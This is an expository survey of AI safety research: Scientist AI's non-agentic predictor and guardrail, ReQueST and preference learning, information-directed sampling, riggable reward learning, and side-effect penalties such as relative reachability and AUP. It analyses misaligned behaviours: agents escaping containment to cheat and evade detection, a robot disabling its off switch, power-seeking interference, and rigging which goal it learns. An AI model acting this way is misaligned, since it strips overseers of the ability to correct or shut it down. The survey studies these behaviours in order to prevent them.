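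Any sequence of observations has the same probability under both theories. For example, nine observations with both on, followed by one with both off, have a probability of $0.9^9\times0.1$, or about 3.9%, under either theory. Even a million more observations would not show which theory is true. But if the morning's job is to save electricity, the robot needs to know whether switching off the light will spoil the food.

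Hibbard's rule would report only the shorter of the two programs, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language. The report would not show that the other program explained the record equally well.

Watching can sometimes settle such a question. If the freezer always started a second before the light came on, the light could not be the cause. If a surrogate happened to switch off the light, that would settle it too, but the food might spoil. The first-stage agent avoids dangerous experiments by leaving them to others, and it can only guess at the results of actions nobody has tried.

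*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a harmless case of the same kind. In one causal model, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in another the reverse is true. No data could distinguish these models, but nobody can change one number without changing the other, so the difference has no practical consequences.

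### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Their Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only answer questions. It consists of a world model, which generates theories about causes and effects, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability of a possible answer $Y$ given a question $X$.

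The world model weights theories much as Hibbard's rule does, by how well they explain the data and how short they are, but it keeps all the plausible ones. The inference machine averages their predictions. If the two theories about the freezer start with equal weight, Scientist AI should assign a 50% chance that switching off the light will spoil the food. More computing power would not change that estimate, because the data don't contain the information needed to choose between the theories.

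Training would have three main steps:

1. Rewrite the data so that claims become records of who made them. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat". Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable that the system has to estimate. Only direct measurements, computed results and proofs go in as facts.
2. Train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, a method that samples objects in proportion to a given score.
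3. Use those theories to produce simulated examples, and train the inference machine on them as well as on real data.

The third step relies on rules being simpler than their consequences. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can practise on games generated from the rules. Similarly, a short theory can supply unlimited practice questions.

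With enough computing power, the estimates should approach the single correct probability for each question. The difficulty is finding the theories, which Bengio and colleagues compare to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They would start the system with all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't miss any that people have already thought of. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

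### Experiments that people carry out

Scientist AI would propose experiments but not perform them. A separate network would suggest them, favouring those with high expected information gain about the competing theories. For practice, the system would pick a possible experiment, draw a theory at random according to its weight, and draw a result that the theory predicts. People would carry out or simulate the chosen experiments and add the results to the data.

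In the kitchen example, switching off the light once would give about 0.76 bits of information about which theory is right, while watching for longer would give none. A person could move the food to another freezer before switching off the light.

Another copy of Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail, checking each proposed action and blocking it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Because it averages over theories, the guardrail would stop someone from switching off the light with food still in the freezer. But it can only account for theories the system has found. If the world model did not include the possibility that the switch controls the freezer, the guardrail could not account for it, and the experiment's safety would depend on the caution of the person at the switch.

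### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on the answers. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of the chance that the bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is higher, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without error.

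A consistent forecast $q$ has to satisfy

$$q=P\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish }q)\big),$$

where "do" means that someone sets the forecast instead of merely observing it. The bank has two solutions. A traffic forecast may have none, if drivers avoid every road that it describes as busy and crowd onto the others.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, but the answer may be wrong once people have read it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead have the system predict the effect of publishing each forecast. Ordinary program code then chooses among the consistent forecasts by stated criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the code looks for the nearest approximation. In the bank example, the code would choose the 5% forecast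 by a rule that people can inspect.

### How goals could return

Bengio and colleagues describe several other ways a system designed without goals could start to behave like an agent. Training could introduce a goal. If designers rewarded the system for accuracy over the long run, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable. The system is therefore trained on a fixed dataset. The 2026 paper also rules out choosing between versions of the system based on what happened after people used its answers, since repeated choices of that kind would favor the more influential versions.

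A hidden aim could also determine the answer to a question that assumes something impossible. The answer is a conditional probability that works out to zero divided by zero, so training does not determine it. The remedy is to reject such questions.

Users could also build an agent around the system. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a goal over time. But someone could ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The guardrail could block harmful answers, but Bengio and colleagues say technical measures are not enough here and also call for laws and international treaties.

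Finally, a theory might explain the data but also contain instructions. Ten extra bits of instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and elaborate plans would need many more than ten. This is a good reason to expect simpler theories that explain the data equally well to be more probable, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

### The safety case of 2026

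The 2026 paper turns part of this reasoning into a theorem about the system's predictor. Designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the odds of that event by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by overall error. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

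They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. To show why $R$ should be small, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 people through 100 messages each, all of which the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

The errors may well not be independent, since a predictor that misunderstood one term in the description of harm could make all 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't need independence, but without it they have no estimate of $R$. They accept that nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly in practice. Testers could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that $R$ is small.

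The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, rather than by what is true. If the data made it seem far-fetched that a light switch could control a freezer, a predictor that approved switching off the light would count as safe, even if the switch did control the freezer. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the limits of learning only by observation.

Another objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to write out its reasoning as statements with probabilities, and that training penalises inconsistencies among them. They concede that this doesn't address knowledge the network cannot express in words.

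### Attaching a goal to a finished model

Hibbard's proposal and Scientist AI both separate the model of the world from the goal. This would suit the robot, which could use the same model for any job it receives in the morning. The job then has to refer to something in the model, and *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on how to specify goals, describes how this reference can fail.

Suppose people show a system recorded scenes and label the ones in which someone builds a bridge. The system looks for a rule, stated in terms of its world model, that matches the labels. One such rule is "someone is building a bridge." Another is "people labelled this scene as bridge-building." More examples can't rule out the second rule, because it matches every label, including the mistaken ones. An agent that adopted it would pursue labels instead of bridges. The essay suggests asking people to judge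 invented scenes in worlds without labellers, but someone would first have to find a way to explain the model's contents to them.

Hibbard's second agent pursues the ratings of simulated people, so it may favour futures that only look good to them. Scientist AI's predictor has no goals, but its guardrail still needs a description of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. Their description can be less exact because the guardrail uses it only to decide which outputs to block, and can allow for several interpretations of it.

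### The programme in 2026

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero planned in 2025 to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. The need for guardrails has since grown more urgent. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

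LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case in July and stated its limits. The argument covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The design is also unfinished. The paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests of the main assumptions to future work.

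LawZero is now working on extensions that act. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves open whether such systems are safe. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before the program may carry out an important action, the predictor estimates that action's benefits, harms and uncertainty.

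## ReQueST: learning what people want without visiting unsafe states

Hibbard's acting agent would learn its goal by showing simulated futures to simulated people. ReQueST also uses simulated futures but asks a real person about them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues designed it for an agent that starts without knowing how its environment works, what its user wants or which states are unsafe. The user knows what they want and which states are unsafe, but has time for only a limited number of questions.

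In earlier methods of learning from feedback, people judged what the agent had actually done, so the robot's owner could tell it that broken cabinets are bad only after it had broken one. With ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), the robot could imagine breaking the cabinet and ask about it.

### How the system chooses its questions

The method has three stages:

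1. Record what happens in the environment, without any reward, and train a model that predicts where each action leads.
2. Use the model to generate imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
3. Let the agent act. It plans ahead with the model and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

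Each label stands for a fixed reward. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks give a step an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would stand still instead.

The best question would be the one with the highest value of information, but Reddy and colleagues could not compute that, because it depends on everything the agent might do later, in an environment they assume nobody has specified yet. They use four substitutes, and each one produces its own question:

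- Uncertainty: the trajectory on which the networks disagree most.
- High reward: the trajectory that the networks rate best. If the user disagrees, the system has found an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.
- Low reward: the trajectory that the networks rate worst. This supplies examples of unsafe states, which ordinary data rarely contain.
- Novelty: the trajectory least like those the user has already labelled.

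Networks can be uncertain about a scene without disagreeing. If four networks all give it a 50% chance of being unsafe, their disagreement is zero. If two give it 90% and two give it 10%, then on average each network's prediction differs from the group's prediction of 50% by 0.53 bits, so the scene is worth asking about.

To find a question, the system searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

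$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is one of the four scores and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the imagined scenes realistic. A small one allows scenes that the agent could hardly reach, which may teach more but may also make no sense to the person judging them.

### The tests of 2019

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, who gave labels according to a known reward. They compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about things they had done in the training environment. One pursued its current estimate of the reward, and the other acted at random.

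In the first task, an agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. Training started from the lower left, so the two comparison agents never came across the trap, but the test started from the upper right. ReQueST had learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the other two failed 75% of the time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a summary by two of the researchers, shows that the ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, so it sometimes failed harmlessly.

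The questions about high reward also helped correct a mistake. In the first examples, the goal was up and to the right of the start, and the networks predicted that going even further in that direction would also earn high reward. The system therefore asked the user about the far corner. The user labelled it neutral, which corrected the predictions before the agent had acted on them.

In the second task, a car had to cover as much of a track as possible without driving onto the grass, and the system received only images as input. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the others stayed below 1,000. Questions about low reward mattered most here, because the system otherwise had few examples of driving on grass. The third test was to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, but the comparison methods could get labels only for 5 to 9. ReQueST could generate images of the missing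 digits and did much better.

These tests favoured the method. In the navigation and digit tasks, the researchers deliberately made the test environment differ from the training environment. When they removed the difference, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. They also wrote the navigation model by hand and trained the image model for the digit task on all ten digits. The results therefore show that a system can learn about dangers by asking about them if it already has a model that can depict them.

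### Who gathers the first data

For the driving task, the system did have to learn its model, and it learned from random driving. A robot that learned this way might break the cabinet before it asked its first question. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same model can serve any number of later tasks, so the early accidents need not be repeated for each one. They also suggest learning the model from recordings of careful experts instead.

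Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried something close to the second suggestion, with real people throughout. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first did the reward-free exploration, spending 160 hours in total steering through the arena with instructions to explore it thoroughly and stay safe. One contractor then spent ten hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

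The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When the researchers deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe.

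That last result is encouraging because nobody had to demonstrate the accident. But it depends on being able to see danger coming. The contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, and the recordings contained plenty of such moments. Rahtz and colleagues point out that there is no such warning when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, since the cup is safe until the gripper opens. The fragile cabinet may be a similar case. If no recording shows a cabinet toppling, the model may not depict it, and in that case the owner would never be asked about it.

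The model was also too poor for testing the finished agent. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues chose some settings by how well the agent performed in the actual arena, and they note that this would not be possible in the real world. In a real building, for example, each trial could break something.

Later researchers have mainly tried to reduce the work for the person answering. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) has the user choose between two whole trajectories instead of labelling every step. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that both methods keep the user waiting while the system computes each new round of questions. In their version, the user spends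 a few minutes playing inside the learned model, where crashes are harmless. The system then cuts the recordings into clips and asks the user which of two clips is better and why.

The user's reason for preferring a clip changes the label used in training. If the user simply prefers the first clip, the label might be 0.75, and the networks fit it best when they rate that clip $\ln 3\approx1.1$ points higher than the other. If the user prefers it because the other clip is unsafe, the label is 1, which no finite difference fits perfectly, so training keeps pushing the two ratings apart. In driving tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that playing inside the model greatly reduced computing time. Giving reasons could make the agent safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or another kind of safety. Their method still starts with recordings that someone made in the real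 world.

### The case against finishing exploration first

ReQueST collects human feedback only before the agent starts work. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, criticise this pattern, which they also see in how companies train AI models on human feedback before release. They argue that an agent with a separate exploration phase gathers information without weighing the downsides of doing so. It will also almost certainly miss some rare but fatal cases, and once it has stopped exploring, it has no plan for dealing with them.

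They study the problem in a bandit with $N$ arms. Pulling arm $a$ gives the result 1 with an unknown probability $\phi_a$, and otherwise 0. How much a person likes a 1 from that arm is a second unknown number, $\theta_a$, and the expected reward is

$$\phi_a\theta_a+(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

If $\phi_a$ is 0.9 and $\theta_a$ is 0.8, that comes to 0.74. The agent sees the results but never the reward. To learn about $\theta_a$, it has to ask the person, who answers yes or no. The agent loses 1 point each time it asks.

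An agent that explores for a fixed time and then stops may settle on the wrong arm and keep losing reward for as long as it runs. If it instead keeps asking questions at regular intervals, it loses reward on the questions at a steady rate forever. Thompson sampling fails because it takes only actions that might be best, and asking a question is never best because it always loses a point. The agent therefore never asks, and chooses among the arms at random.

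Jeon and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses how likely each action should be by minimising

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss at this step})^2}{\text{expected information gain at this step}}.$$

Suppose the robot's best guess at a job earns 0.7 on average, the right choice would earn 0.9, and working teaches it nothing more. Working then loses 0.2 per step, and asking loses 1.9, which is 1.7 more. If the robot asks with probability $q$ and a question yields $g$ bits, the ratio of squared expected loss to bits gained is $(0.2+1.7q)^2/(gq)$, which is smallest at $q=0.2/1.7$, or about 12%. Once its guess loses only 0.01 per step, the robot asks about 0.5% of the time. It asks less often as its expected loss from working shrinks, but it keeps asking as long as it expects any loss.

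Jeon and Van Roy prove that the total loss over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\,(2N)^{3/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

so the average loss per step falls towards zero. They also ran the method with 16 arms, averaging over ten random problems. Its total loss grew roughly as $\sqrt T$, much more slowly than the bound. Two agents that first tried every arm and every question 100 or 500 times still failed to find the best arm in a significant number of cases, and their losses kept growing in proportion to $T$.

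The experiment is better evidence than the theorem. With 16 arms, an agent that pulls them at random loses about 0.3 points per step on average, and the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss until about 4 trillion steps. The result against exploring in a separate phase also assumes that this phase stays the same length however long the agent then runs. If the agent tries everything $n$ times, its remaining error is about $1/\sqrt n$, so its total loss over $T$ steps is roughly $n+T/\sqrt n$. Designers who know $T$ can choose $n$ in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, and the loss then grows only as $T^{2/3}$, slower than the $T^{3/4}$ in Jeon and Van Roy's guarantee.

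The bandit also lacks the fatal cases that motivate it. No arm does lasting damage, and no step loses more than 2 points. Jeon and Van Roy want an agent that explores infinitely often, which Cohen and colleagues proved dangerous in a world with traps. Jeon and Van Roy's argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and asking questions is burdensome. The robot could use it to decide how often to ring its owner, but not whether to push the cabinet to see what happens.

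### Choosing whom to ask

Learning the goal while pursuing it brings a further danger. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human values, has set out three requirements for a learner: it should want to learn, it should not steer what it will learn, and it should do no harm by learning. The first is built into ReQueST, because its designers make it ask for labels. ReQueST largely meets the second, because it gains nothing from getting one label rather than another while it is still asking. It meets the third only if someone has collected the initial data safely.

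An agent that earns reward while it is still learning what counts as reward may well violate the second. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It would ask her even if it lost a point by doing so, since 9 is still more than 1. Yet by either standard it would have done better without the penalty, since a banker would have 10 points instead of 9, and a doctor 1 instead of 0.

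Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change which goal it should expect to end up with. They tested the example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave each goal a weight of one half. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with an agent designed to pursue whichever goal she would name.

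| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | True reward | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

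In the second row, the agent can already predict what it would hear and avoids hearing it. This also breaks the first requirement, because the agent no longer has an incentive to learn.

In the last row the process isn't riggable, since both parents are equally likely to give either answer, but the choice of parent still affects the goal. This can be bad, as in a chess example where a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals. Each goal keeps its 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Such a balance is fragile, according to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an informal companion to the paper. If the child found one parent's diary, the two answers would probably no longer be equally likely, and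 the child would again have a reason to choose between the parents.

The stronger condition is that the goal should depend only on facts the agent can learn but can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with instructions in an envelope. An agent told to follow what someone wrote an hour ago can only find out what the instructions are, but if it is told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write them itself. This can be fixed by telling the agent to follow what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a message, but it would learn nothing about its goal by doing so. The redesigned agent in the table likewise uses the answer that a fixed route to the mother would have produced.

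Jeon and Van Roy's bandit satisfies this condition by assumption, because the person's preferences are fixed numbers that no question can change. A real owner may still be deciding, and the robot's questions could influence the decision. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent that, designers must settle in advance whose answers count and what counts as asking, which is hard when the owner has put off choosing the robot's job until morning.

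## Keeping future tasks possible while the objective is open

An owner who has not yet decided what a robot should do can still want it to keep as many future tasks possible as it can. If the robot breaks a cabinet tonight, for example, nobody can ask it to move that cabinet tomorrow. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this preference into a reward. The agent has a current task, followed by an unknown second task in the same environment, with no reset in between. Besides the reward for the current task, it earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do whatever comes next.

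### A reward for what the agent can still do

In state $s$, the auxiliary reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one goal state. $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal from $s$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a goal two steps away counts 0.81, and a goal the agent can no longer reach counts zero. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ at each step before that. $\beta$ sets the weight on future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal, so nobody has to list the tasks.

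The robot starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three cells and has to get to the top right. The cabinet stands in the cell between, and entering that cell breaks it permanently. The direct route takes two steps, and the route through the bottom row takes four. There are 11 states, five with the cabinet standing and six with it broken. The table shows the sum of $\gamma^{N_i}$ for each group of goals once the robot has arrived.

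| Possible future goals | Cabinet standing | Cabinet broken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states with the cabinet standing | 4.10 | 0 |
| 6 states with the cabinet broken | 4.79 | 5.15 |
| Average over all 11 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

A robot that takes the detour can still break the cabinet later, so it keeps most of the value of those goals too. If arriving is worth 1 point, the robot takes the detour once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.5. If $\beta$ is above about 28, it never arrives, because it scores more by standing in the middle of the bottom row, close to everything. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task.

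Older methods reward only the ability to return to the starting state, which amounts to having a single future task. They fail when the job requires something irreversible. An agent making an omelette loses this entire reward when it breaks the first egg, and then has no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. If the reward covers many possible future tasks, the agent loses more of it by starting a fire than by breaking an egg, because the fire rules out more of those tasks.

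### Saving the sandwich

Krakovna and colleagues found that the simple version of their method can reward an agent for interfering with people. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich, and the agent can either do nothing or keep taking the sandwich away. The two possible states, eaten and uneaten, are equally likely to be the future goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, doing nothing earns the agent $0.45\beta$ from the next step onward, while keeping the sandwich from the person earns $0.855\beta$ because both goals stay within reach.

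They call this interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. The incentive could apply well beyond the sandwich example. Krakovna warned on the podcast AXRP that an agent that still has this incentive may try to control its surroundings so that people can't close off options. That would be a form of power-seeking, a convergent instrumental goal.

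The remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have reached the goal. If $s'$ is the state to which the baseline would have led, the value of task $i$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big].$$

The reference agent let the person eat the sandwich, so it can never reach the state where the sandwich is uneaten, and the robot earns nothing for that goal by saving the sandwich. Taking the sandwich away therefore earns $0.405\beta$, less than the $0.45\beta$ for doing nothing. But if the robot breaks the cabinet, it can no longer reach the states where the cabinet is standing, while the reference agent still can, so the robot loses as much as before. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no policy earns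 more auxiliary reward than the baseline.

In such environments, the method creates the same incentives as a penalty that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) had proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If $R(s;y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from $s$, again discounted by the number of steps, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

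$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

### Results on the grids

The 2020 experiments used small simulated grids. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it gets stuck, or to the side, where the agent can still move it. In the coin grids, boxes block the way to two or three coins, and an agent that rushes to collect them leaves the boxes stuck against walls. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the other grids.

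| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the exact method with a baseline did well in every test it completed. The reward for returning to the start did well in Sushi only because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return and the reward is always zero. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. Using a neural network to estimate how hard each goal is to reach worked in larger environments, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest grid.

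### What would have happened anyway

The proof covers only deterministic environments. Suppose a person walks through the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock it over, and should not break the vase itself when the person wouldn't. To do both, it would have to know in advance which will happen this time. It could find out in a simulator that replays the same random numbers, but not in a real building.

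Doing nothing is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an AI driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. If the AI's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seat.

Designers must also choose when the comparison begins. Suppose an agent on its way to a shop opens the front door, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline restarts after every action, the open door and the broken vase become the default, and the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning gives the agent a reason to close it, but can also make an agent undo its own work. An agent that has earned its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may put it back, because without the agent the vase would have broken. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna found none of the available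 baselines satisfying, partly because a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs.

Krakovna also doubts that any useful measure of side effects can be independent of human values. Knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool is harmless unless the water was special in some way, and only someone who knows what people care about can tell which states to distinguish. Describing the states therefore requires specifying part of the goal, as does writing the cost function in SWEET.

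### Charging for gains as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces future tasks with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could earn under the $i$-th of these after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

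$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

which the agent scales, multiplies by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts from its ordinary reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough in the tests. Turner and colleagues explain this by the overlap between goals: spilled paint gets in the way of a great many of them.

Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as less able. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off to correct its reward, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the robot keeps running. With $\gamma=0.9$, running forever is worth 10 points. If the robot does nothing, the designers switch it off and it can earn 0, whereas if it disables the switch, it can earn 10.

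A plain reward for keeping options open rewards the robot for disabling the switch. The future-task reward with a baseline is neutral because the reference agent is off and can't reach any new goal, so those goals add no reward whether or not the robot disables the switch. The current task may then favor disabling it. AUP penalizes the 10-point gain as much as it would a 10-point loss.

In five small grids, attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoided every side effect. A version that penalised only losses of attainable utility failed only the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed that test too, and in another it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would have passed if it had used AUP's baseline and its absolute value, which penalises gains as well as losses. The experiment therefore supports those two choices more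 than it supports random auxiliary rewards.

The agent that passed had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the switch. If it had idled for one step, it could still have disabled the switch at the next, so the measured difference was small. Krakovna and colleagues found the same contrast between the two kinds of penalty, but warned that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

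Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the penalty to language-model agents. Overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action, and the penalty grows as the scores get further from those of a cautious default. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones. This adjustment keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, but it can't prevent the first one.

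### A robot with no task

Both methods lead a robot with no task to do nothing. Under AUP, doing nothing has no penalty, and the theorem about the baseline shows that without a task the baseline is optimal. Designers who want the robot to explore would have to replace the task reward with something like information gain and use the penalty to limit that exploration.

The robot would then break the cabinet if it expected to gain enough information. In the small grid, breaking it lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.47, a lasting loss of about $0.34\beta$. If the robot gets 1 point per bit and expects 5 bits from seeing inside, $\beta$ has to be around 15 or more to protect the cabinet. AUP would also penalize the robot for picking up a key that opens three more rooms, which a useful explorer should do.

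The bigger obstacle is that the robot needs to know which options an action destroys, but it is supposed to learn this by exploring. The 2018 implementation of relative reachability has this problem. It initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, and corrects this as the agent observes transitions. When the agent first enters a new corridor, it therefore treats everything it could reach before as lost, just as it does after breaking the cabinet. It can distinguish the two cases only by trying to go back.

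The experiments allowed for this by letting the agents make their mistakes first. Turner and colleagues had their agents act at random for 4,000 episodes. The results in the table above come from the last 1,000 episodes of at least 50,000, after exploration had ended. They show how an agent behaves once it knows its grid, and exclude the vases it broke while learning. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly solves safe exploration, and suggest combining it with safe exploration methods.

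An agent could get some of the missing knowledge by watching. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that an agent can learn from the order of its observations which actions are reversible. If cabinets in its recordings go from whole to broken and never the other way, it doesn't need to break one to learn that the damage can't be undone.

### The agent's options and other people's

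Even with a perfect model, these methods protect the wrong party's options. A robot that locks the cabinet and keeps the key can still do anything with it, while its owner can't. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward the agent for what others will be able to achieve. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives, on top of its own reward weighted by $\alpha_1$,

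$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where each $V$ is a guess at how good the state is for whoever acts next, $P(V)$ is the probability of that guess, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient".

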